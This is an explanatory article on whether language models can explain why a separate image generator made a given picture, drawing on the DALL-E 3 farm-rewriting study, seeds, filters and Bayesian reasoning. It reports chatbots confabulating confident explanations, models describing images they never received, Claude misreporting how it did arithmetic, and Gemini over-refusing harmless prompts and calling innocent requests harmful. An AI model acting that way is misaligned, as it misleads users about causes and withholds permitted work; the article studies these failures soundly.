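# Can language models diagnose why another AI system produced a given output?

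## What it means to explain another system's output

When a user asks a chatbot for a picture, another system usually makes it. If the user then asks why the picture looks the way it does, the chatbot has to explain that system's work from outside. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a typical dairy farm, expecting a barn, and gets cows on green pasture under a blue sky. If the user asks why the cows are outdoors, the chatbot might immediately give a reasonable-sounding answer, such as that most farm photographs in the training data show pasture, or that the word "typical" calls up an idealised scene.

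The *explainer* is the language model asked to explain an output. The *target* is the system that produced the output, which can be an image generator, as here, or another language model. A *diagnosis* is a claim about what caused the target's output, and it can be true or false. Researchers have a fairly good idea of the cause in the case of the farm picture. *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025) traced the pasture in pictures from DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI generator, mainly to an automatic step that rewrote the request before the image was generated. A chatbot that attributed the pasture to the training photographs would have given a plausible diagnosis but missed the main cause.

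AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* points out that some people, including journalists, ask chatbots why they did something and treat the reply as if it meant something.

### What the explainer has to go on

At the larger companies, a chat model passes the user's requests to the image generator. According to OpenAI's developer manual page *Image generation*, the chat model revises the user's message and sends the revised text to a separate image model. xAI's *Image generation* describes the same arrangement, in which the chat model decides when to call the image tool, writes the prompt, chooses the image's proportions and returns the finished image with its own text.

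When the user then asks why, the explainer has the user's words and general knowledge from its training about farms, photographs and image generators. It may also have the prompt that went to the generator, if the product keeps that prompt in the conversation. It may have the picture too, since a second manual page titled *Image generation*, this one from OpenAI, describes an interface that accepts images in the conversation as both inputs and outputs. If the user instead copies a picture from one company's product into another company's chatbot, the explainer receives only the picture and whatever prompt the user pastes with it.

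The explainer has almost no access to the target's internals and cannot see the pictures the target learned from. Public documents help little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists the training data as public internet material, material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Nobody can work out from this list how many of the farm pictures had cows in a field.

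### How the two kinds of system work

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program running the network picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The network's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes on a particular run.

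A language model answers "why did you do that?" by the same procedure it uses to generate any other text. Sarkar's central argument in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) is that producing an explanation is another execution of the model, and the resulting text does not come from looking back at the earlier run. He is writing about language models that explain their own output. The argument is stronger when a language model explains the output of a separate image generator, because the language model never held the generator's activations.

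*ShareGPT-4o-Image* (2025) describes two main families of image generators in its survey of earlier work. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. An autoregressive model treats a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary and predicts them in order, much as a language model predicts text. Both procedures normally involve chance. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices, so the same prompt with a new seed will usually give a different picture.

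Companies often keep the design of a commercial generator secret. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began producing pictures in March 2025, reportedly did so autoregressively, according to *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025). *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), also written without access to the design, proposed four candidate architectures and ran a classifier over GPT-4o's images. The classifier kept labelling them as diffusion-made, which the paper took as strong evidence for a hybrid with a diffusion stage at the end. This is decent evidence, though a classifier can only choose among the types it has learned. A year later, OpenAI again declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model was diffusion, autoregressive or a mixture, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. The conclusion in *GPT-ImgEval* is therefore a supported guess, and a chatbot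 that describes a generator's workings with complete assurance usually has less evidence to go on.

### Three meanings of "why"

A user who asks "Why are the cows on pasture?" may be complaining about the picture and want to know what is wrong with it. The explainer can answer by comparing the picture with the request and with the world. It might point out that most dairy cows in industrialised countries live indoors, so this farm is not typical. That requires seeing the picture and knowing something about farming, but no knowledge of the generator. Descriptions of a fault are often mistaken for causes. "The generator defaulted to an idealised scene" sounds like an explanation, but it mostly repeats that the scene is idealised.

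Someone using the same words may want to know what made the difference: the word "typical", something the chat model added, a tendency of the generator, or the random seed. Answering means naming a feature of the input or the system and claiming that the picture would have been different without it.

Or the user may want to know what happened inside the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from a text model, the company's chatbot Claude. The researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Reading such a circuit took the researchers a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. An explainer outside the target can't give this kind of answer. It can say that the generator removed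 noise step by step, but that is true of every picture a diffusion model makes, so it doesn't explain the cows.

The main question in explaining an output is what made the difference to it. Answering that question is useful because the user then knows what to change next time. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to language models, using "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments on changed inputs can test. It leaves aside the internal computation and the training data behind the behaviour.

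Something is a *cause* of an output if changing it, and nothing else, would have changed the output. The altered case is called a *counterfactual*. For example, Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Called with 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the two parameters a and b and left the arithmetic alone, the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs, so the names "max" and "min" were a cause of the mistake.

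The counts matter because these systems are random. A single output may change by chance, so "would have changed the output" has to mean "would have changed how often such an output appears". Let *p* be the probability of the feature with the suspected cause present, and *p*′ the probability with it removed. The larger the gap between *p* and *p*′, the more the suspected cause mattered. For Gemma the estimates are 87 and 3 per cent. The same definition applies to images. One can change a phrase in the prompt, generate thirty images with each version, and count how many show a pasture.

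This sense of "cause" needs some care because it gives a picture endless causes, including the electricity supply. The relevant causes are those that explain the contrast the user has in mind, such as why the picture shows a pasture rather than a barn, and the electricity supply has no bearing on that. People manage with this sort of explanation every day. As Sarkar observes, they explain one another's behaviour through contrasts and counterfactuals and hardly ever mention neurons.

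Backup causes are harder to identify. Suppose the user had typed "on green pasture" and the chat model had added the same words. Deleting either phrase alone would still leave the cows on green pasture, so an experimenter who tested one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither phrase mattered. To detect their effect, the experimenter has to remove both together.

Training data also counts as a cause under the definition, since a generator trained only on pictures of barns would presumably draw barns. But hardly anyone outside the company can retrain the generator to find out which pictures mattered. An explainer can therefore attribute any picture to the training data, and almost nobody can check that diagnosis.

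### Where an answer can come from

The most reliable source is a record of what the system did. OpenAI's image tool returns one in a field called revised_prompt, which contains the text the chat model passed to the image generator. In OpenAI's example, the user requests a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, which the request left open, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and the style is "warm, heartwarming". A user who wonders why the picture is so sentimental can find the likely reason there. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the company's cloud service gave programmers the same kind of record for DALL-E 3 and did not let them turn off the rewriting. The record shows what text the generator received. Concluding that the added words made the difference requires a further inference,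 though a modest one when they name exactly what appears in the picture.

Often the explainer has no record, or has one that doesn't contain the answer. It then has to infer a probable cause from the input, the output and general knowledge. This is a legitimate method, used by mechanics who listen to an engine and by the researchers who ran their classifier over GPT-4o's pictures. How reliable an inference is depends on the evidence behind it, and a careful explainer says that it is inferring.

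*Introspection* is a system's report on its own internal states, based on access to those states, though researchers dispute what should count as access. A chatbot cannot introspect on a separate image generator because it has no access to the generator's internal states. If the chatbot replies "I chose a pasture because it looked inviting", the "I" is conventional phrasing and does not refer to the system that produced the image.

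Products do not always separate the two systems clearly. If the chat model wrote the image prompt, it was one of the causes of the picture. The record can show that it added the grass, but why it did so is a question about the explainer's own processing. The systems are even harder to separate when one network generates both text and images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of the chat model.

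However, a model explaining its own output does not necessarily have access to the computation that produced it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers to get 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, but they had found a different method in its internal computation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. If so, Claude inferred its account from general knowledge and worded it in the first person. The example shows that first-person wording is not evidence of introspection, though it concerns only text and a simple sum and does not show that models never introspect.

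### Right by luck

A *confabulation* is a plausible explanation that the explainer offers as fact but did not form in a way that tracks the real cause. Anthropic uses "confabulate" for giving answers that are plausible but untrue. Under the definition here, a confabulation can be true, because the definition depends on how the explainer arrived at the answer. Sarkar coined "exoplanation" for a statement that looks like an explanation but has no grounding in the mechanism behind the output, and he likewise allows that it may or may not be correct.

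The idea that an ungrounded explanation can be correct long predates chatbots. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people explained their own judgements and behaviour, and concluded that people largely work from ready-made theories about what would plausibly cause what. They attributed accurate reports to the "incidentally correct employment of a priori causal theories". On their account, people get it right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and get it wrong when it is neither. Anyone who answers from plausibility, human or not, will be right when the plausible cause is the real one, but whether language models fail in the same pattern as people needs to be tested.

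One correct diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that an explainer has traced the causes of an output. Suppose, for illustration, that an explainer that always gives a stock answer is right in eight cases out of ten, and one that traces the causes is right in nine. A single correct answer then favours the second explainer by odds of only 9 to 8. A case in which the stock answer is wrong would distinguish them much faster.

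The dairy farm example could supply such a case. Suppose two similar pictures both show cows on grass. For the first, the user asked for a pasture and the chat model passed the request on unchanged. For the second, the user asked only for a dairy farm and the chat model added the grass. An explainer that tracks the cause would explain the two pictures differently, while one that relies on how they look would give the same explanation for both and be wrong about at least one.

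## What determines the image a generator produces

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a picture of "a dairy farm with three brown cows, a red tractor next to a blue barn, and no people." The picture comes back with four cows, a blue tractor next to a red barn, a farmer in the doorway and a lush meadow that the user never mentioned. These are familiar faults, and they can enter at different points between the typed words and the finished file, so explaining a fault requires working out where it entered.

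### Before the generator receives a prompt

The user's text is the only cause of the picture that everyone can inspect. What it leaves out affects the picture as well as what it includes. The request above doesn't specify a breed, weather or camera angle, but a picture needs all three, so later stages supply them. Those stages determine more of the picture when the request is shorter.

Hidden instructions are one such source. A company usually places its own text before the conversation to tell the chat model how to behave, and that text can cover how it writes image prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in early test pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned the instructions under which ChatGPT wrote prompts for DALL-E 3, and ChatGPT began to specify more varied people. A user who then asked for a portrait of a veterinarian got a picture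 that depended partly on company text they had never read. Such instructions typically go wrong by making the chat model add too much. In early versions, the added detail sometimes put people into scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. The same kind of addition could explain the farmer in the doorway.

The image can also depend on the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's image tool can either draw a new picture or edit one already in the conversation, and by default the model chooses which. If it edits, the red barn may be left over from an earlier picture. The model can also choose the size, quality and background. A programmer can fix these settings in advance, but someone who has only the last request and the last picture can't tell which settings applied.

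The next source is *prompt rewriting*, the automatic step mainly responsible for the pasture in the farm pictures. In DALL-E 3, it added detail to vague requests, removed the names of public figures and described branded objects generically. Its typical faults are unwanted additions, small changes in meaning and stereotyped scenes. Users can't tell from the picture alone whether a detail came from the rewriting, but they can check the rewritten text if the product shows it.

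### How rewriting changed the farm pictures

Sheng and colleagues measured how prompt rewriting affects DALL-E 3's images of dairy and pig farms. They used three wordings for each type of farm: "A dairy farm", "A typical dairy farm", and a longer request for an image that accurately shows what most dairy farms look like, with equivalents for pig farms. Each wording came in four versions, one with no country and three that named one (the United States, Germany and New Zealand for cows; the United States, Spain and Australia for pigs). The researchers ran each of these 24 prompts with and without an instruction against rewriting, and generated 100 images for each of the resulting 48 prompts, or 4,800 in total.

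The instruction came from OpenAI's documentation. It cited the user's need to test the tool with extremely simple prompts and ended with "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". OpenAI had warned that nothing would reliably stop the rewriting, so the researchers recorded the prompt that DALL-E 3 actually used. The instruction worked in 99 or 100 per cent of cases with the two shorter wordings but failed with the longer one, where the rewriting continued in a simpler form.

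GPT-4o then sorted the images into outdoor, indoor and unclear. The first author checked them all by hand and corrected 4.8 per cent. The results below are for the prompts that named no country. "Outdoors" means cows on pasture, or pigs on pasture or in mud.

| Request | Normal rewriting | With the instruction against rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| "A dairy farm" | 100% outdoors | 60% indoors |
| "A typical dairy farm" | 100% outdoors | 56% indoors |
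| What most dairy farms look like | 94% outdoors | 77% outdoors (rewriting continued) |
| "A pig farm" | 99% outdoors | 96% indoors |
| "A typical pig farm" | 99% outdoors | 82% indoors |
| What most pig farms look like | 91% outdoors | 81% outdoors (rewriting continued) |

The rewritten prompts explicitly described the meadow. In one, "A dairy farm" became "a vast field of lush, green grass under a clear blue sky". Asking for realism did not help much. In an example from VISST, a newsletter whose publishers hosted a talk by Sheng, a request for an accurate picture of most dairy farms became a "typical dairy farm landscape" with Holsteins on green grass and a large red barn.

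Rewriting was a large cause of the outdoor scenes, by the definition in the previous section. With rewriting, all the pictures for "A dairy farm" showed pasture. Without it, 60 per cent showed cows indoors, so at most 40 per cent showed pasture. For "A pig farm", the outdoor share fell from 99 per cent to at most 4 per cent without rewriting. The generator's own tendency to draw outdoor scenes could explain some of the dairy pictures but almost none of the pig pictures.

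When prompts named a country, rewriting pushed the pictures of dairy farms towards pasture, which made those for New Zealand more accurate. With normal rewriting, at least 90 per cent of the dairy pictures were pastoral for every country. Without it, the short wording produced pasture in 4 per cent of pictures for the United States, 6 per cent for Germany and 29 per cent for New Zealand. In reality, fewer than 3 per cent of lactating cows in the United States have access to pasture, compared with 99 per cent in New Zealand.

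ChatGPT no longer uses DALL-E 3 to generate images. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes*, GPT-4o's image generation became the default in April 2025, and Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 from its cloud service in March 2026. The study is good evidence that a hidden rewriting step can determine what a picture shows, but not of how ChatGPT draws a farm today.

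### Rewriting when the user wants a particular picture

Someone who only wants a nice picture of a farm may not mind a stereotyped one, but rewriting is a bigger problem when the user has an exact image in mind. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an online experiment. Each participant saw an existing image and tried to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts. The experiment randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts alone. They did not know which system they were using or that their prompts might be rewritten. The analysis covered 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts.

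To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the original, using CLIP, a neural network that converts pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 when prompt rewriting was suppressed, but only 0.0069 higher when it was on. Rewriting therefore removed 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage (95 per cent confidence interval, 40 to 76). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant detail or subtly changed the meaning.

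The 58 per cent is a share of DALL-E 3's total advantage, which was only about 0.19 standard deviations. Copying an image is also about the hardest test for rewriting, because rewriting adds things. But the hidden instruction did not prevent all rewriting, so the experiment compared heavy with light rewriting and may understate the damage.

Jahani and colleagues took prompts that people had written for DALL-E 3 and ran them through DALL-E 2. These prompts were 24 per cent longer on average than those written for DALL-E 2, but they produced no clear improvement. Longer descriptions helped with DALL-E 3 and not with DALL-E 2, so whether a chatbot is right to say "your prompt wasn't detailed enough" can depend on the generator.

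### From words to numbers

The generator can't use words directly, so in the usual design another neural network, called a *text encoder*, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the generator uses throughout its work. The encoding affects which objects get which properties. If the prompt asks for a red tractor and a blue barn, the encoded prompt contains both colors and both objects, but nothing in the design guarantees that "red" stays with "tractor". Barns in photographs are often red, which makes it easier for the colors to get swapped.

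OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3 gives an example of this kind of leak. The prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar, and specified only the man's ethnicity. The woman tended to share his ethnicity when the prompt described him as Asian, but not when it described him as African. The leak depended on the particular word, so knowing that attributes leak between figures would not have been enough to predict which word would cause it.

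Negation fails for a related reason. "No people" still puts "people" into the encoded prompt. Captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so a generator trained on captioned pictures gets few examples of how "no" should affect the image.

A reader can see these faults by comparing the request with the picture, but the comparison doesn't show which step caused them. If the request was for a red tractor beside a blue barn and the picture shows a blue tractor beside a red barn, the error could come from the encoder, the generator, or a step that rewrote the prompt. If the colours are correct in the rewritten prompt, the swap happened after that step.

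### The seed and the steps

In a diffusion model the seed fixes the noise that the picture starts from. Write *x* for the noisy picture at step *t*, and *c* for the encoded prompt. At each step the network estimates the noise in the picture, ε(*x*, *t*, *c*), and the program removes part of it. Many systems make a second estimate with an empty prompt, ∅, and exaggerate the difference between the two:

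ε̂ = ε(*x*, *t*, ∅) + *w* [ε(*x*, *t*, *c*) − ε(*x*, *t*, ∅)]

The number *w* sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. At *w* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary estimate, and larger values usually make pictures follow the prompt more closely but vary less. If the encoded phrase "no people" steers the picture towards people, a larger *w* strengthens that effect. Some tools therefore have a separate box for unwanted things. Its text replaces the empty prompt in the formula, which then steers the picture away from them.

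The early steps mostly settle the layout, and the later ones fill in detail. Wrong counts arise because the number of cows is mostly settled while the cows are still blobs, and no part of the procedure counts them. An autoregressive generator can also miscount, because it samples each visual token at random, constrained by the tokens before it. If it has generated the beginnings of a fourth cow, it tends to generate the rest.

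How much the seed affects an image depends on how strongly the prompt and the generator's training already favour one result. Sheng and colleagues did not set out to measure the seed's effect, but their figures allow a rough estimate for DALL-E 3. When their instruction stopped the rewriting of "A dairy farm", the generator received the same words 100 times and drew an indoor scene in 60 per cent of the pictures. If nothing else in the service varied, the seed alone determined which pictures were indoors. Two pictures from that prompt would then differ on whether the cows are indoors with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent. For "A pig farm", at 96 per cent indoors, the probability is about 8 per cent. The seed therefore came close to deciding the setting for cows but had little effect on it for pigs.

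This makes it easy to misjudge why a retry succeeded. A user who adds "realistic" to the dairy farm prompt and gets a barn may credit the word, even though the old prompt would have produced a barn more often than not. If a language model rewrites the request, its rewriting is also random, so a second attempt can differ in both prompt and seed. The seed isn't visible in the picture. It also isn't among the options that OpenAI lists for its image tool, so a programmer using the tool can't keep the seed fixed while changing a word.

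### Filters and finishing

Safety filters check both the request and the finished image. With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT could refuse a request, blocklists screened for certain words, and classifiers checked the user's messages and the finished image. ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, also filters at both stages, with newer components. A language model checks requests before they reach the generator, and a separate safety model monitors both the input and the finished image.

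Silent changes to an image are harder to notice than a refusal, although a refused user may not learn which check caused the refusal. When DALL-E 3's output classifier detected a racy image, the system sent the same prompt back to the generator with a special flag that steered the denoising steps away from such images. Because the user's prompt had not changed, it would not explain why the final image looked so tame.

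Filtering and rewriting can also happen in a single step. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Before any blocking, 22.0 per cent of the images generated in the ordinary mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7 per cent in "thinking" mode, where a reasoning model works on the request first. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones and draw those. Results from such prompts are a poor guide to ordinary use, but an innocent request that resembles a forbidden one could presumably be rewritten in the same way.

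In post-processing, the program saves the generated picture in a chosen format, and heavy compression can blur fine lettering. OpenAI also attaches metadata about the picture's origin and an invisible watermark called SynthID. These help people establish where a file came from, but not why the generator produced a particular detail, such as a red barn.

### What the training data contributes

Training happens before any request and affects every picture, most strongly in the details the prompt doesn't specify. When prompts left such details open, DALL-E 3 tended towards white, young, female figures and a Western point of view. More specific prompts reduced this tendency.

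The images also depend on what a company removes from the training data. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent imagery, partly because they had made the model less likely to generate women. The sexual material they removed contained a disproportionate number of women. No one could tell from a picture with too few women in it that filtering was the cause.

A stereotype that recurs across many pictures doesn't by itself show that the training data caused it. Earlier researchers, discussed by Sheng and colleagues, had predicted that generators would draw pastoral farms because the standard image collections mostly show livestock outdoors. DALL-E 3 did draw pastoral farms, but without prompt rewriting, most of its farms were indoors. The prediction therefore came true largely because of the rewriting. How much the photographs contributed to the remaining outdoor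 scenes is still unknown.

### How current products differ

In the example in OpenAI's manual, the chat model GPT-6 Astra writes the prompt and the image model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst draws the image. OpenAI explains that a programmer can also bypass the chat model and send a prompt directly to the image model. This doesn't guarantee that the prompt will be used unchanged, since DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts by default even when programmers called it directly.

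OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 with a new setting for programmers called complexity. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), this setting controls how much the model plans a scene before drawing it, and so how much the scene contains. A crowded farmyard might therefore result from the setting. The thinking mode introduced with Images 2.0 is another possible cause, because it can search the web and use what it finds. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reports that this mode can also make up to eight related images in one pass, with consistent characters and objects, so an odd detail in one picture may have come from the plan for the whole series.

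Google's design puts text and images in the same model. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes Nano Banana as the image abilities built into Gemini, Google's family of chat models, and lists Nano Banana 2.1 as the main model for everyday use. An older edition says the more expensive Nano Banana Pro uses "Thinking" to follow complex instructions. The vendor APIYI, citing Google's documentation, says that programmers can't turn off thinking in Gemini 3 image models, and that the models make interim images to test the composition. In APIYI's own tests, the programmer received these drafts along with the final picture. If a draft had three cows and the final picture had four, the programmer could tell that the extra cow appeared after the draft.

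Some Gemini models also use pictures that the user never supplied. *Developer Guide* (Schmid, 2026) describes a Nano Banana 2 feature that retrieves real images from the web and uses them as visual context. If a barn in the generated picture copies one from a search result, that search result explains the barn better than the prompt or the training data does.

Access to the rewritten prompt depends on the product and the user. Programmers can read it in OpenAI's revised_prompt field, but the manual page does not specify whether ChatGPT shows it to ordinary users. In the DALL-E 3 period, Sheng and colleagues complained that the public had not been told that prompts were being rewritten.

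A chat model that wrote the image prompt itself can look it up later if the product kept it in the conversation. If the image service rewrites the prompt internally, as it did when programmers called DALL-E 3 directly, a chatbot has access to the rewritten prompt only if the service returns it and the program passes it on. A single model that handles both text and images may have no separate rewritten prompt, in which case the nearest equivalent is its written reasoning and draft images.

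### Which stages leave a trace

The last column of the table assumes a reader who has the user's request and the finished picture and nothing else.

| Stage | What it can change | Typical fault | What the reader can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's text | Anything it mentions or leaves open | Vague or ambiguous request | The full text |
| Hidden instructions | How the chat model writes prompts | Unrequested people or attributes | Nothing directly |
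| Conversation and settings | New picture or edit, size, quality, amount of planning | Leftovers from an earlier picture | The picture's shape, but not who chose it |
| Prompt rewriting | Setting, style, added objects, removed names | Stereotyped scenes, shifted meaning | Additions, but not their source; the rewritten prompt would show it |
| Web search and retrieved images | Facts and appearance of real things | Details copied from a source | Nothing reliable |
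| Text encoding | Which property belongs to which object | Swapped colours, ignored negation | The fault, but not the stage |
| Seed | Layout, and whichever outcome the prompt leaves open | A good prompt that fails on one try | Nothing in one picture; repeated runs show the spread |
| Step-by-step generation | Number, position and shape of objects | Wrong counts, merged objects | The fault; interim images may show when it arose |
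| Safety filters | Whether a picture appears, and how tame it is | Refusal, or a silently altered scene | A refusal, but not a silent second run |
| Post-processing | File format, sharpness, watermark | Blurred fine detail | Some compression damage, but not the watermark |
| Training data | Defaults wherever the prompt is silent | Stereotyped people and places | A pattern across many pictures, with several possible causes |

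## How a chatbot arrives at its explanation

Several of the stages in the table leave no record that a user can see, but a chatbot will usually explain the picture anyway. When a user asks why the cows are outdoors, the chatbot answers from the conversation and its general knowledge of image generators.

### From the question to the answer

The chat program first assembles the *context*, which is everything the language model receives before it writes its reply. This normally includes the company's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and the new question. If the conversation contains a picture, another neural network converts it into numbers that the language model can process alongside the words.

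The rest comes from the explainer's weights. Its training text probably included manuals, research papers and many complaints about AI pictures, so it can connect a familiar fault, such as garbled lettering, with the usual causes. Most of this knowledge is about image generators in general rather than the one that made this picture.

The model writes its answer token by token, without necessarily listing and scoring the possible causes first. It is more likely to name a cause that people often mention when discussing similar pictures. For a stereotyped picture of a farm, that cause is probably the image generator's training data, because so many writers blame it for stereotyped AI pictures. A model that writes out its reasoning first may list several causes, but it has no more evidence for choosing between them.

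The same evidence can lie behind "The training data is probably responsible, though a rewritten prompt could have the same effect" and "This happened because of the training data", but chatbots tend towards the second kind of sentence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which chatbots stayed overconfident even when they were wrong. The university suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is, because low stated confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. High stated confidence is much less informative. The research did not cover explanations of images, but there is no obvious reason why the problem would be smaller for them.

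### When general knowledge is enough

Experts often work the same way and get good results. If the user asked for a farm with "no people" and a farmer appeared in the doorway, anyone who knows image generators would immediately suspect the phrase "no people", because generators often mishandle negation. The user can check this diagnosis by deleting the phrase and generating a few more pictures. A chatbot that gives this answer has made a sound inference without seeing inside the generator.

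In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse people in historical scenes where they made no sense, including black Nazis. Skewed training photographs were an unlikely cause, since photographs of Nazis overwhelmingly show white people. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* said Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make them more diverse, and its writer had already seen ChatGPT do this to his own prompts for DALL-E 3. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* also blamed the chatbot, which added its own interpretation to a request before sending it to a separate image model, Imagen 2.

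Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's own account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts.

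The first cause fits what the reporters wrote, although Raghavan mentions only "tuning" and doesn't say whether it affected the prompt, the image model or both. Outsiders would have had difficulty identifying the second, because one refusal doesn't show that a model has become more cautious. Gemini's own explanations didn't help, because it told some users that their requests for pictures of white people were harmful, whereas Google said the model was misjudging innocent requests.

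### Two causes that predict the same picture

The images of black Nazis counted against one of the obvious explanations, but an image of a pasture doesn't, because skewed training images and a hidden rewrite of the prompt would both produce it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how much this difference matters.

Take two rival diagnoses of a pasture scene:

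- *Skewed training images*: the generator draws pasture 94 per cent of the time, whether or not anything rewrites the prompt.
- *Hidden rewrite*: the generator draws pasture 94 per cent of the time when the rewriting step is on, and 4 per cent of the time when it is off.

Suppose the explainer gives the first explanation a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. These starting probabilities, or *priors*, are assumptions, but it is reasonable to favour the training images. Sheng and colleagues examined the 8,000 captions that OpenAI used to test how well DALL-E 3 follows prompts. Of the 93 that involved cattle, 58 described pastoral scenes and 6 described cows indoors in pens. OpenAI says it did not specifically train on that collection, but captioned photographs elsewhere may well have a similar slant.

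The explainer now sees a pasture. The probability of the first diagnosis becomes

(0.8 × 0.94) / (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.94) = 0.8

The 0.94 cancels, so the picture doesn't help decide between the two diagnoses. A hundred more pasture pictures made the same way wouldn't help either, because both diagnoses predict each one equally well.

Next, the user switches the rewriting off and generates a new picture, which shows cows indoors. For simplicity, this example assumes that every picture shows either a pasture or an indoor scene. Under the first diagnosis, the probability of an indoor scene was 0.06, and under the second it was 0.96. The odds, which were 4 to 1 in favour of the training images, are now 0.8 × 0.06 to 0.2 × 0.96, or 1 to 4. A second indoor picture makes them 1 to 64.

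| Evidence so far | Skewed training images | Hidden rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| Pasture, rewriting on | 80% | 20% |
| Then one indoor picture, rewriting off | 20% | 80% |
| Then a second indoor picture, rewriting off | 1.5% | 98.5% |

If the first picture without rewriting had shown a pasture instead, the odds would have gone from 4:1 to 94:1 in favour of the training images. The user would have learned more from either result than from any number of pictures made with the rewriting on.

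Sheng and colleagues measured both the 94 and the 4 per cent in DALL-E 3, but they used different requests, and only the request that gave 4 per cent named the United States. With rewriting on, that same request gave at least 90 per cent pasture, so the contrast is still realistic.

Under these priors, "training data" is the best single guess before anyone runs the test, so a chatbot can reasonably offer it. The chatbot is mistaken if it leaves out the 20 per cent chance of another explanation, or treats the pasture in the picture as confirmation.

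Both causes can also act together, as they may have done for "A dairy farm". A third, mixed diagnosis might be that once the rewriting stops, the generator draws indoor scenes 60 per cent of the time and pasture 40 per cent. Two indoor pictures would hardly distinguish this from rewriting alone. But six indoor pictures and four on pasture would be about 600 times as probable under the mixed diagnosis as under rewriting alone.

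The rewriter also has training biases. GPT-4, which rewrote the prompts for DALL-E 3, learned from text, and plenty of text about dairy farms describes green fields. "The training data caused it" could therefore be true of the rewriter but not of the image generator. The user needs to know which system is responsible, because bypassing the rewriter would avoid its bias but not the image generator's. Sheng and colleagues could only speculate about why the rewriter favoured pasture. They suggested that the company might have judged routine farming practices too disturbing for the public, which would be a policy decision and have little to do with training text.

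### Where the inference breaks down

The calculation assumed that the explainer had the picture, but language models don't reliably notice when they lack one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about images in 20 categories, with the images removed. More than 60 per cent of the time, on average, the models confidently described visual details they had never received. Adding instructions common in evaluations raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. The questions asked what an image showed, not why a generator had made it, so applying the result to diagnosis is an extrapolation. Still, if an upload fails without warning, a chatbot could well explain a farm picture it never received.

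Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real images and of missing ones, so reading the answer won't reveal the problem. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead compares a model's answer with the image to its answer without it. A user can do something similar by asking for the explanation in a new conversation without the picture. If the chatbot gives the same explanation, the picture probably contributed little to it.

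Training can reduce the problem. The method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) stopped models from answering as if a blank image were real. The models still sometimes accepted a wrong image of the right kind, which for a farm would mean explaining a picture of another farm's barn. The training also made them decline to answer about some valid images.

Even an explainer that receives the picture may misread it. GPT-4o rarely misread the farm pictures when sorting them, but the question was easy. In roughly two-fifths of the labels the researcher corrected, it had seen metal pens and answered "indoors" when the animals were outside. An explainer that makes this mistake will base its explanation on an indoor setting that isn't in the picture.

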